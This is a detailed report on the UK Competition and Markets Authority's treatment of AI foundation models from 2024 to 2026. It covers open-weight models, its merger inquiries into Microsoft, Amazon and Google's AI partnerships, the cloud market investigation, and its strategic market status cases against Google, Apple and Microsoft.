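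The concerns were about the reach of a few companies across the value chain. A chart that Cardell presented divides the chain into nine areas, from computing power to office software, and marks where Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple were active. Google appears in eight, Microsoft in seven, Amazon in four, and Apple and Meta in three each. Meta's three are data, model development and social media. It may have been willing to publish weights partly because, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, it had no large business renting out computing power or selling access to models that free weights might undercut.

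The CMA identified three risks:

- Firms that control inputs such as computing power, data or expertise could restrict access to them. They might do so to protect their own models, or to protect an older business, such as a search engine, from new products built on someone else's model.
- Firms that control routes to customers, such as phones, search engines and office software, could favour their own models by pre-installing them or making rivals' models work less well.
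- Partnerships could extend the power of large firms by giving them influence over developers that might otherwise compete with them.

The third risk was the most visible. The CMA had found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Nvidia and the five companies on Cardell's chart, including Microsoft's partnership with Mistral. Most did not appear to involve a stake of 50% or more in the partner, and the CMA suspected that the parties had designed some of them to avoid merger rules. It also acknowledged that independent developers might need such deals to succeed.

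All three risks are predictions about what firms could do. The CMA argued that the largest companies had both the ability to steer the market and a motive to do so, since AI threatened some of their existing businesses. It did not report that any of them had yet cut off a competitor. It based its case for acting early on the history of digital markets. Cleary Gottlieb described the concerns as classical antitrust theories, and regulators had applied similar reasoning to earlier technologies.

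Open models address only part of this. They make control over the inputs to pre-training less damaging, but a newcomer still needs chips to run a model on and a place on people's phones. A partnership may reduce the supply of open models if it gives a developer a reason to sell through its partner's cloud instead of publishing weights. The CMA itself said, more generally, that it would be concerned if powerful partnerships or integrated firms were "steering the market away from diversity".

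### Who pays for the best open models

The CMA recorded a serious objection to its own argument. Many of the most capable open models came from the best-funded firms, such as Meta and Google, which had more computing power and could hire more experts. Mistral, too, had hundreds of millions of dollars in funding. One contributor told the CMA that open development depended on continued support from large technology companies, in which case open models can hardly free the market from those companies.

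David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker take this further in *Open (For Business)*, the 2023 paper the CMA had cited on the meaning of openness. They accept that open systems can be more transparent and that others can reuse and extend them, but deny that openness by itself spreads power more widely. Someone who downloads a model does not also get the computing power, data and labour needed to train its successor, or enough chips to serve millions of users, because these stay with the companies that already had them.

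Widder, West and Whittaker also argue that a large company can profit from what it gives away. Outsiders find faults in an open system, write tools for it and improve it, and the company can use their work in its own products without paying. Examples include PyTorch and TensorFlow, free software from Meta and Google for building AI models. Developers who use these tools produce work that fits easily into the companies' systems, and they already know the tools if the companies hire them. The three add that companies appeal to openness when lobbying against regulation.

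The CMA had listed PyTorch and TensorFlow among the benefits of the open-source ecosystem. The two accounts are compatible, since free tools can save a start-up money and also strengthen the company that made them. The example is somewhat weaker because Meta transferred PyTorch to an independent foundation in 2022, but the argument about computing power does not depend on it.

A US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), came to a similar view in July 2024. Its *Competition innovation research* contrasts Meta's plan to own 350,000 H100 chips by the end of 2024 with the few hundred at leading universities. Because of such constraints, the agency thought open weights were unlikely to substantially affect the advanced-model industry. It was more hopeful about products built on models, where even a few open models could make it easier to enter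 the market.

Defenders of open models mostly make their case about those products. Khan argued that start-ups using open weights can spend their money on the product instead of on training, and are less exposed if a model's owner suddenly raises the price of access. She compared open weights to Linux, the free operating system now used at the New York Stock Exchange and the CERN physics laboratory. Large companies pay for much of the work on Linux, but none of them can charge the others for using it. On this view, who paid for a model matters less than whether they can later withdraw it.

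The comparison has limits because thousands of people can each improve a small part of Linux, while a new foundation model needs one expensive training run. If Meta stopped publishing weights, users could keep and fine-tune the old ones, but they could not easily produce the next generation together. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a statement on its website, also draws on the history of open-source software. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, so it can benefit when those models spread, whether or not they make the market for models more competitive.

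The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. A start-up that needs a good model for a particular product gains from free weights today, even if they come from Meta, but a company that wants to challenge OpenAI at the frontier gains much less. Widder, West and Whittaker's objection applies most strongly to the hope that open models will keep the frontier competitive, because a few rich firms decide whether a strong open model will be released next year.

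### Other authorities in the summer of 2024

The FTC was the most enthusiastic of the authorities. Its technology staff published a note, *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*, on 10 July 2024. In *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC’s August Open Commission Meeting*, Andy Jung, a lawyer at the American think tank TechFreedom, quoted the staff's view that such models support innovation, competition and consumer choice and reduce costs. Some also run on people's own devices, which can improve privacy and security. TechFreedom, which favours light regulation, also submitted written comments for the meeting, *FTC Open Meeting August 1 2024* (2024). These argued for using the FTC's existing consumer-protection powers against misuse rather than new laws such as SB 1047, an AI safety bill then before California's legislature.

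The FTC's term "open-weights" covers any model whose weights are publicly available, whatever the licence. The CMA's definition of "open-source" also requires a fairly permissive licence, at least on paper. Khan dealt with the difference by adding conditions, warning in her speech that a licence could prevent developers from using a model to compete meaningfully, that an owner might close its models later, and that criminals were already using open models to commit fraud and make sexual images of people without their consent.

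France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published its opinion on generative AI on 28 June. It also thought open models could lower barriers to entry, but it warned that the conditions for using and reusing them could lock users in. A developer could then lock users in through the licence from the start, without needing to close its model later.

On 23 July the European Commission's competition chief and the heads of the CMA, the FTC and the US Justice Department's antitrust division signed a joint statement. Its three risks closely match the CMA's: concentrated control of inputs, the extension of existing market power into AI, and arrangements between key players. But the signatories named only three principles: fair dealing, interoperability and choice. Interoperability, the ability of different products to work together, had been part of choice in the CMA's version.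 Diversity was no longer a separate principle, though the signatories wrote under choice that people would benefit from diverse products and business models. They also said each authority would still make its own decisions under its own laws.

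## Merger inquiries into the AI partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google

The CMA could only urge firms to follow its principles, but it could block a merger or attach conditions to one. In April 2024 it announced that it would make more use of its merger powers to examine partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. It had counted at least 90 such partnerships and suspected that the parties had structured some of them to avoid review. By March 2025 it had decided five cases. It found that only one was a merger it could review, and it cleared that merger.

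The CMA feared that a large firm might use an investment to neutralise a possible rival before anyone could tell how serious a threat the rival was. It did not assume that most partnerships were harmful, and it also wanted to find out which kinds the merger rules covered. It named four features that would increase its concern:

- Either party has power over an input that is critical to developing models, such as computing power.
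- The models are highly capable and have significant future potential.
- Either party has power in a market where firms use the models or could use them, such as office software.
- Either party gains influence over how the other develops or deploys models, particularly if they exchange information and their incentives align.

The list does not include whether the developer publishes its weights, though this affects how much harm such influence can do. A partner with influence over a closed developer might be able to keep rivals from using its current model, but if the developer has already published the weights, the partner can only affect later models.

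### When a partnership counts as a merger

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can review a deal only if it creates a "relevant merger situation". To qualify, the deal must bring two businesses under common ownership or control and pass a test based on UK turnover or share of supply. If the deal has already taken effect, the CMA normally has four months to decide whether to open an in-depth investigation.

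The law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, such as a majority of the votes. De facto control is the ability to determine a company's commercial policy without such an interest. Material influence, the lowest, is the ability to affect that policy but not determine it. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that a move from a lower level to a higher one also counts as a change of control, so the CMA can review an investor's relationship with the same company more than once.

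Material influence often comes from shares or a right to veto strategic decisions, but it can also come from a contract. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* that a company can have this influence without owning any part of another company, if it has made that company sufficiently dependent on it. For example, a developer that can get enough chips for its next model from only one cloud company may hesitate to sell through a rival cloud in case its supplier responds by delaying the chips.

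In 2024 a deal passed the turnover test if the acquired business had UK turnover of more than £70 million. It passed the share-of-supply test if both businesses supplied the same kind of product and together had at least 25% of its UK supply. The CMA has wide discretion over how to describe the product and measure the share. This discretion matters for young AI companies, which may have many users but little revenue.

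The CMA assesses whether a deal has a realistic prospect of substantially lessening competition only if the deal meets these conditions. At this stage it would normally consider open models as alternatives that might limit what the merged firm could charge. Four of the five cases ended before this stage.

| Partnership | Decision | What settled the case | Did the CMA assess the effect on competition? |
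|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | Microsoft had not gained material influence | No |
| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | The deal was a merger but was unlikely to harm competition | Yes |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | The deal failed the turnover and share-of-supply tests | No |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence | No |
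| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Microsoft had long had material influence but had not gained de facto control | No |

### Minority investments in Mistral and Anthropic

Mistral was the only one of the four developers known mainly for open models. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft was investing €15 million (about $16 million) in the company, a small sum compared with the hundreds of millions Mistral had raised from other investors. Microsoft's computing power was probably more important to Mistral than the money. According to the CMA's invitation to comment, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Microsoft would supply Mistral with supercomputing capacity for several years, and Mistral would make its models available on Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

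The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Competition and Markets Authority Regarding the Microsoft-Mistral AI Partnership* (2024) that the deal did not meet the legal criteria for a merger and that the CMA should not intervene. The CMA also concluded that the deal did not meet the criteria because, Fortune reported, Microsoft had not gained the ability to "materially influence" Mistral's commercial policy. The CMA therefore did not have to assess how much Mistral's open models restrained the prices of closed ones, or whether the partnership had given Mistral a reason to publish fewer open models.

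Amazon's investment in Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, was about 250 times as large. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) gives the terms. Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, through notes convertible into non-voting shares. Amazon became Anthropic's main cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to train future models on Amazon's own chips and to offer them on Amazon's Bedrock platform. Amazon also gained the right to be consulted on significant business issues and to advise Anthropic's management. The supply, distribution and licensing agreements were non-exclusive.

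The CMA thought such terms could contribute to material influence, but it did not decide whether they had done so here. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA tried various descriptions of what the two companies both supplied but found none that gave them a 25% share. The decision does not discuss open models, and the CMA did not publish the descriptions it tried, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them took account of models that people download and run themselves.

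Google had also invested in Anthropic, committing $2 billion in 2023 according to the business news site Verdict. According to TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks*, Google held non-voting shares and convertible debt, supplied cloud computing, distributed Claude on its Vertex AI platform and could advise on important business decisions. The CMA found that none of this gave Google material influence over Anthropic.

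The CMA did not decide whether Google and Anthropic met the share-of-supply test. Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Google Anthropic Investigation* quotes a passage showing that the CMA had considered calculating their share on the basis that they offered "two of the leading FMs [foundation models] globally". That description could have excluded many open models, whose developers competed on price or on particular tasks. But the test only establishes whether the CMA may review a deal, so the CMA could still have considered those models when it assessed competition.

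### Inflection and the hiring of a team

Inflection was a start-up with its own foundation models and a chatbot, Pi, designed to be a supportive companion. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of its staff, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and for a promise not to sue over the hiring. The CMA removed the price from its published decision, but ITPro's *Microsoft swerves anti-trust probe over Inflection AI ‘arrangements’* cites reports that the deal was worth about $650 million.

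Microsoft argued that this was ordinary recruitment. The employees had resigned and accepted its offers individually, and Inflection still owned Pi and could develop it. UK merger law distinguishes between taking over a business and acquiring "bare assets", such as equipment or workers that a firm could find separately on the open market. To decide which had happened, the CMA examined whether the assets were worth more to Microsoft because they had already been used together, and whether part of Inflection's business had continued inside Microsoft.

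In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA concluded that Microsoft had acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots. The team brought established projects and shared ways of working, and could start on Microsoft's products immediately. The CMA considered the team and its know-how enough to count as a business even without the licence, because AI products quickly become obsolete unless people with the right expertise keep developing them.

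This reasoning also suggests a limit to the protection that open weights offer. If a large company hired the team behind an open model, others could keep using the model but might never get a successor to it.

Inflection's turnover was too low for the turnover test, so the CMA applied the share of supply test. It used figures from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates website traffic, for UK visits to 14 chatbots in February 2024. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi together received between 60% and 70% of the visits, well above the threshold. Copilot and Pi each received at most 5%, so the deal met the test only because the CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's, on the basis that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019.

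Having established that it could review the deal, the CMA considered whether losing Inflection as a rival might harm competition in consumer chatbots or in foundation models for businesses. It found little evidence of harm in either. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots and was not gaining share. Inflection thought that Pi's emotional intelligence set it apart, but many competitors knew little about the company, and Microsoft's internal documents rarely mentioned it. Inflection's service for businesses was at an early stage, and potential customers thought established suppliers could match everything it offered.

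The CMA mentioned open models only in the background to its decision, where it explained that developers release models on a spectrum from open to closed. It did not cite them as a reason to clear the deal. Competitors often named Meta and Mistral, which had both published strong open models, as rivals alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the CMA counted Mistral among the companies that put competitive pressure on Inflection. But it treated both as suppliers of chatbots and models in general, and did not examine whether their published weights added to that pressure.

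Visits to chatbot websites are a poor measure of how widely businesses use open models. Mistral's own chatbot, Le Chat, had between 0% and 5% of the visits, but a company that downloads a Mistral model and runs it on its own computers does not add to that figure. The CMA acknowledged other gaps in the data, such as the absence of visits through apps, and did not put much weight on the precise shares when it assessed competition.

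### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI had the largest of the five partnerships. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property and had for years been its only cloud provider. During the inquiry, Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019, but the CMA was by then years too late to review the first investment. The CMA had not investigated in 2019 because the AI sector was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK.

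Microsoft's existing influence over OpenAI became more important as OpenAI grew, but that did not count as a new merger. To establish one, the CMA had to show that Microsoft had gone from influence to de facto control. The CMA began gathering evidence in December 2023, after OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him.

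The CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had been influential in the events surrounding Sam Altman's dismissal and return as OpenAI's chief executive, but had not driven them. OpenAI's board told Microsoft less than an hour before announcing the dismissal. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to leave, and Microsoft did not have the decisive say over the new board.

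The CMA also examined how the partnership worked day to day. Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI's decisions, but its money and computing power gave it other ways to apply pressure. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but later supplied examples of how Microsoft used its position. In 2023, for instance, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead.

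There was also evidence that OpenAI acted independently of Microsoft. OpenAI made a deal with Apple, launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers and raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, much of it from other investors. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power, though it kept a right of first refusal over new capacity and remained the only cloud provider for OpenAI's API. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its commercial policy.

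If the case had continued, open models could have been central to it. The CMA's main concern was that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, which would harm other cloud companies and makers of office software. In April 2024 the CMA had reported that Amazon's and Google's platforms already offered Meta's open models. Microsoft would gain little by keeping OpenAI's models from its rivals if customers considered Meta's a good substitute for GPT-4, but otherwise even a large supply of open models would not solve the problem.

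The published decision does not discuss open models. The closest evidence the CMA gave on whether they could replace OpenAI's models was that customers in its separate study of the cloud market considered OpenAI's the best available. This suggests open models were not perfect substitutes, but a business may accept the second-best model if it is much cheaper. The decision also omits part of a clause limiting what Microsoft and OpenAI could do with OpenAI's models, so readers cannot tell whether the agreement restricted publishing the weights.

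### Whether the inquiries achieved anything

The CMA did not require changes to any of the five partnerships. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports critics' suspicion that government pressure on regulators to promote economic growth had influenced the OpenAI decision. The suspicion had some basis, because in January 2025 the government had replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business.

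The timing of the OpenAI decision is weaker evidence of political pressure than it looks. The CMA formally launched the inquiry on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day, according to Silicon UK's *CMA Drops Microsoft’s OpenAI Probe Amid Government Growth Focus* (2025), but it had been collecting evidence for 15 months. It had also closed the Mistral case one day after the formal launch, before the change of chair, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024). The published reasons plausibly explain the OpenAI decision without political pressure, but they are hard to check because the CMA removed much of the evidence for confidentiality and acknowledged that no "bright line" separates strong influence from control.

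The main defence of the CMA is that four of the five deals were outside its powers, so it could not impose remedies on them. Joel Bamford, its executive director for mergers, told businesses that the Google decision provided "greater clarity", Computer Weekly reported. Companies learned from the five cases that hiring a team can be a merger and that a contract for computing power can contribute to material influence. The law firm Weil asked whether the cases had clarified the CMA's powers or were the last stage of an unpredictable era of merger control.

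A partnership can harm competition even if merger law does not cover it. The CMA stressed that its OpenAI decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns, and it had warned in 2024 that some harmful arrangements might fall outside merger control. It had originally worried about a web of partnerships, but it judged these deals one at a time. Even if neither Google nor Amazon controls Anthropic, for example, Anthropic might be reluctant to do something that both investors opposed.

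The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI loosened during the inquiry. Microsoft gave up its right to send an observer to OpenAI's board in July 2024 and part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power in January 2025. The CMA linked the new computing terms to OpenAI's growing demand and did not claim credit for them.

The Act that created strategic market status has since changed the merger thresholds, with effect from January 2025. The turnover test now requires more than £100 million instead of £70 million, which exempts more small companies. But the Act also added a test aimed at large buyers. The CMA can now review a deal if one party has at least a 33% share of supply and more than £350 million in UK turnover, and the other has a sufficient connection to the UK, even if the two don't supply the same product. A large cloud company that invests in a developer with little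 revenue could therefore meet the share and turnover requirements through its cloud business alone. The CMA would still have to show that the investment gave the company at least material influence, which it did not find in Google's case and left undecided in Amazon's.

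## Control of the cloud, search and mobile services on which open models depend

Suppose a British firm wants to sell estate agents an assistant that writes property listings and answers tenants' questions. It downloads an open model for free, so no developer can later raise the price of that model or withdraw it. But the firm still has to run the model on another company's chips and reach estate agents through another company's search engine, phones or office software. A few large companies supply most of these services and also sell their own assistants.

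| What the firm needs | Likely supplier | What the supplier could do | Would using its own hardware help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips to run the model | Amazon, Microsoft or Google | Overcharge, or make leaving expensive | Yes |
| A ready-to-use copy of the model | A cloud company's model marketplace | Promote its own models instead | Yes |
| Current information from the web | A search engine | Give its own assistant better access | No |
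| Customers searching online | Google | Rank the firm low | No |
| A place on customers' phones | Apple or Google | Reject the app, or pre-install a rival | No |
| A place in customers' office software | Microsoft | Bundle its own assistant, Copilot | No |

The firm can avoid the first two problems by buying chips, but only if it has enough work for them. If a chip costs £2 an hour to rent or £25,000 to buy, leaving aside electricity and staff, buying pays off after 12,500 hours of use. That takes about 17 months if the chip runs day and night, but more than four years if it runs eight hours a day. A start-up that doesn't yet know how many customers it will have is likely to rent.

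A business could avoid the cloud by choosing a model small enough to run on the customer's own device, but on a phone it would then depend even more on Apple or Google, which control the operating system.

### Marketplaces for models

In April 2024 the CMA described the marketplaces where cloud companies offer models from several developers. Amazon's Bedrock offered models from Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI alongside Amazon's own. Google's Vertex AI offered Google's and Anthropic's models and many open ones, including Mistral's. Microsoft's Azure offered OpenAI's models and a range of open ones.

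For now these marketplaces widen the firm's choice, because it can try several models through one account and pay only for what it uses. But the CMA warned in a footnote that they might become "mechanisms of control over FM distribution". It did not explain how, but a cloud company could display its own models first, run them more cheaply, or design its security and billing tools to work best with them.

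A firm using an open model depends less on any one marketplace than a firm using a closed model, since it can get the same weights elsewhere. The CMA named Hugging Face, GitHub and Kaggle as other hosts, though Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns Kaggle. If the firm leaves a marketplace, rebuilding everything it has connected to it may be harder than replacing the model.

### The cloud investigation

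The CMA had already begun to examine the cloud companies. Ofcom, the communications regulator, referred the cloud market to it in October 2023 for a market investigation, a more formal process than the review of foundation models. An independent group of experts from the CMA's panel published its final decision on 31 July 2025.

According to the summary of that decision, the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. The group looked separately at infrastructure, meaning raw computing power, storage and networking, and at platform services, the tools for building and running software on top of it. It estimated these shares of supply for the UK and the European Economic Area:

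| Provider | Infrastructure | Platform services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

The group concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. Microsoft and Amazon had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, and new rivals had to spend heavily on data centres and could not recover the money if they failed. As an illustration, the group calculated that British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5% above a competitive level.

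Fewer than 1% of customers switched cloud provider each year. One reason was egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their systems. Another was that each cloud has its own features and interfaces, and staff who know one may not know another. But the group found that discounts for committing to a level of spending did not harm competition, and that the free credits that attract many start-ups did not harm it at present.

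It did object to Microsoft's software licences. Amazon and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for a product such as Windows Server than Microsoft charged its own cloud customers for it. This could affect the estate agents' assistant even though its model is free. If an agency keeps its records in Microsoft's database software, holding them on Azure may be cheaper, which gives the firm a reason to run its model there too.

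The group found that AI had not yet materially changed competition between cloud companies. Few customers rented AI chips, and most of those were model developers. Revenue from selling access to models was rising but still a small part of the cloud companies' business. AI had a limited effect on which provider customers chose. The group expected all of this to matter more over time.

These findings suggest that the marketplaces had not become the points of control that the CMA feared in 2024. But the group examined how AI affected the cloud market, not how the cloud companies affected competition in AI. It also found that ordinary infrastructure could not replace AI chips, so a share of 30–40% of all infrastructure is weak evidence of who controls the supply of the chips that run an open model. It found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google were much stronger in AI chips and related services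 than other cloud companies.

The group recommended that the CMA's board give priority to investigating whether Microsoft and Amazon had strategic market status in cloud services. It considered this the only effective way to deal comprehensively with the problems it had found.

### Strategic market status and the cloud commitments

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 created this status, and the CMA has been able to use it since January 2025. The Act followed a 2019 report in which a panel led by the economist Jason Furman warned that many digital markets tend to "tip" towards a few large firms.

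To designate a firm, the CMA must show that it has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity linked to the UK, and that its position is strategically significant, for instance because many other businesses rely on it. The firm must also exceed a turnover threshold, which excludes start-ups. The CMA has nine months to investigate and must consider how the activity is likely to develop over at least the next five years, which is how long a designation lasts.

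Designation allows the CMA to impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules for the designated firm, after a further consultation. It does not imply wrongdoing or itself change what the firm may do. A requirement must be a proportionate way to promote fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. These aims resemble three of the CMA's principles for foundation models, but the Act has no separate aim of sustaining diversity. The CMA could more easily use the Act to stop a cloud company from obstructing open models than to ensure that anyone publishes them.

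On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to follow the group's recommendation for now. The CMA announced that Microsoft and Amazon were taking "material steps" on egress fees and on making their clouds work with others, and that it would keep these steps under review. Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* points out that the commitments are non-binding. The board also decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, which would give it another way to examine the cloud licensing problem.

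AWS and Microsoft had lowered their switching fees by October, but the CMA thought they should do more, according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026). On 19 November the CMA asked for evidence by 3 December on two technical obstacles to switching, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026). The first is identity and access management (IAM), which controls who may use which parts of a system, and the second is Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across many computers. If a firm has set up either to suit only one cloud, moving its model to another takes more work.

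Lower egress fees may not achieve much on their own. Luke Hogg and Sophia Bulla of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, call abolishing them "benignly unproductive" and argue in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (2026) that lawmakers should instead tackle how large cloud companies bundle their products. The estate agents' firm might also save little from lower fees, since it can download the weights again at its new provider and needs to move only its own data.

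### Google Search and the Gemini assistant

The CMA designated Google as having strategic market status in general search and search advertising on 10 October 2025. *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) found that Google handled more than 90% of UK search queries, and that more than 200,000 British firms together spent over £10 billion a year on its search advertising. Microsoft's Bing, the largest traditional competitor, had less than 5%.

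The designation includes AI Overviews (the generated summaries above search results) and AI Mode (a tab where Google answers questions at greater length). The CMA considered both to be part of the search product. It left out the Gemini assistant, even though Gemini sometimes uses Google Search to answer questions. In those cases, Gemini sends a query to the search engine and combines the results with other material to write its reply, a process developers call grounding. Google told the CMA that this happened for a minority of prompts. The CMA concluded that Gemini was a user of Google Search, and that this use alone did not make it a search service.

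The CMA then found that people sent ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity, Meta AI and Gemini together between 5% and 10% as many queries as they typed into Google Search, and sent Gemini alone less than 1% as many. Many of the queries to assistants were requests to write something or generate ideas. In a survey, between 5% and 9% of consumers said they used assistants frequently or most often to look up simple facts, find a website or find something to buy.

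Several publishers disagreed with Gemini's exclusion. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, called Gemini an inseparable part of Google's plan to turn its dominance of search into dominance of AI, according to Press Gazette's *Google search, AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover designated for UK regulation*. There is also some tension in the CMA's reasoning, because it looked five years ahead to assess Google's power but decided whether to include Gemini based on how people used it in 2025, when assistants were spreading quickly. However, the evidence was mixed at the time, and the CMA can add Gemini's search functions later if it consults first.

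The decision matters to anyone building a rival assistant on an open model, because a downloaded model contains no information about events after its training. The estate agents' firm, for example, would need search results to answer a question about this month's mortgage rates. Google sells outside developers a grounding service through Vertex AI, but the published decision omits the details that would show whether Gemini gets better terms than they do.

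The CMA also found that many of the barriers protecting Google Search would affect assistants that tried to compete with it. Google pays for or controls many of the places where people start a search, including its Android phone software and Chrome browser, and these also give it data that others may lack. A new company that built its assistant on a model with free weights would still face both barriers.

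In June 2026 the CMA imposed three conduct requirements on Google. The first, on 3 June, was also the first under the Act, according to *The tiger awakes* by the law firm Steptoe. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI. The CMA expected this to strengthen news organisations' position in negotiations with Google. It might also help rival AI developers a little, because Google could no longer use news articles in its AI features without publishers' agreement.

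The other two followed on 17 June. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. This gives the estate agents' firm some protection if it competes with a Google product, though it can still lose visitors when an AI Overview answers their question on Google's page. The CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to provide free tools for transferring a person's search data to another company, with that person's agreement. Google had already offered such a tool voluntarily.

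An estate agent could therefore give a new assistant years of search history, which would help it personalise its answers. But the firm offering the assistant would have to persuade customers one at a time to share their histories, and those histories could not replace Google's index of the web. None of the three requirements covers the terms on which other assistants can use Google's search results.

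### Phones and office software

The CMA also found in October 2025 that Apple and Google both have strategic market status in their mobile platforms, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services*. A mobile platform includes the phone's operating system, app store and browser. The estate agents' firm needs the platform owner to accept its app, and may need access to phone functions that the platform owner's assistant already uses.

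Here the CMA has so far relied more on agreement. It accepted voluntary commitments from Apple and Google on their app stores instead of imposing conduct requirements, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*. The commitments may make it easier to get an app onto a phone, but an app that customers have to find and install is still at a disadvantage against a preinstalled assistant.

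Office software could be more important for a product aimed at businesses. The CMA opened its investigation of Microsoft, the fourth under the Act, on 14 May 2026. It counted more than 15 million commercial users of Microsoft's business software in the UK. It argued in its *Invitation to comment* that the country would gain most from AI assistants if they could integrate easily with the systems people already use at work.

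On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. The proposal covers operating systems for personal computers and servers, productivity suites such as Office, security software and databases. Before it imposes any rules on AI, the CMA plans to investigate whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools and whether other providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) page gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

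This is the closest the CMA has come to investigating AI assistants under the Act. None of its four cases has concerned assistants as a separate activity, so ChatGPT, the most popular assistant, has been relevant mainly as a possible competitor to Google Search.

### What became of the work promised in 2024

In its April 2024 update, the CMA named computing power, mobile ecosystems, search and productivity software as areas where it might use its new powers. By December 2026, it had designated firms in search and mobile platforms and proposed to do so in productivity software. It had chosen not to open a case on computing power, the service a firm with a free model is most likely to need first.

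The CMA also promised three publications specifically about foundation models: a paper on AI chips, a joint statement with the Information Commissioner's Office (which enforces data protection law), and a general update in autumn 2024. The CMA lists none of them on its page for the review, whose timetable ends with the technical report of 16 April 2024, though it may have published some of the work elsewhere. The CMA now says on the page that it is "embedding" its work on AI across the organisation.

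In other cases, the cloud group considered the rental of AI chips, and the search team commissioned research on how consumers use assistants. Neither case was a study of Nvidia's position as the main chip supplier. That gap matters for open models because a firm that buys its own hardware to avoid relying on the cloud companies may become more dependent on Nvidia.

Doing this work through other cases has the advantage that they can lead to binding rules, unlike the principles. But each case covers one activity, and the CMA's concern in 2024 was about companies active in many at once. Without a further update, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether the CMA still thinks open models are keeping the market diverse.

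### The government's growth instruction

The CMA's priorities changed during these investigations. The government wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, and in January 2025 it made Doug Gurr the CMA's chair. In May it issued a strategic steer, a non-binding statement of the priorities it wanted the CMA to consider, with growth and investment first. The CMA promised to work faster and more predictably. For example, Cardell announced in March 2025 that it would publish a "roadmap" of possible measures during each designation case, so that firms knew what to expect.

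Supporters of the change can argue that it gets results faster. The CMA opened its Google search case in January 2025 and imposed the first requirement in June 2026, more than 16 months later. If it had opened a cloud case in May 2026 and worked at the same pace, the first requirement would have come in autumn 2027. Microsoft and Amazon lowered their fees within seven months of the board's decision. A lighter approach may also encourage companies to build data centres in Britain, which firms that run open models also need. Steptoe welcomed the cloud settlement as a good sign for companies' future dealings with the CMA, which it thought was becoming a "deal-maker".

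Critics argue that the CMA is giving up too much. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* predicted that the decision would prompt questions about whether the CMA was under-using its powers. The cloud group had investigated for nearly two years and found problems that lower egress fees do not solve, such as the high cost of entry. Companies may also offer less in negotiations if they think the CMA is reluctant to designate them.

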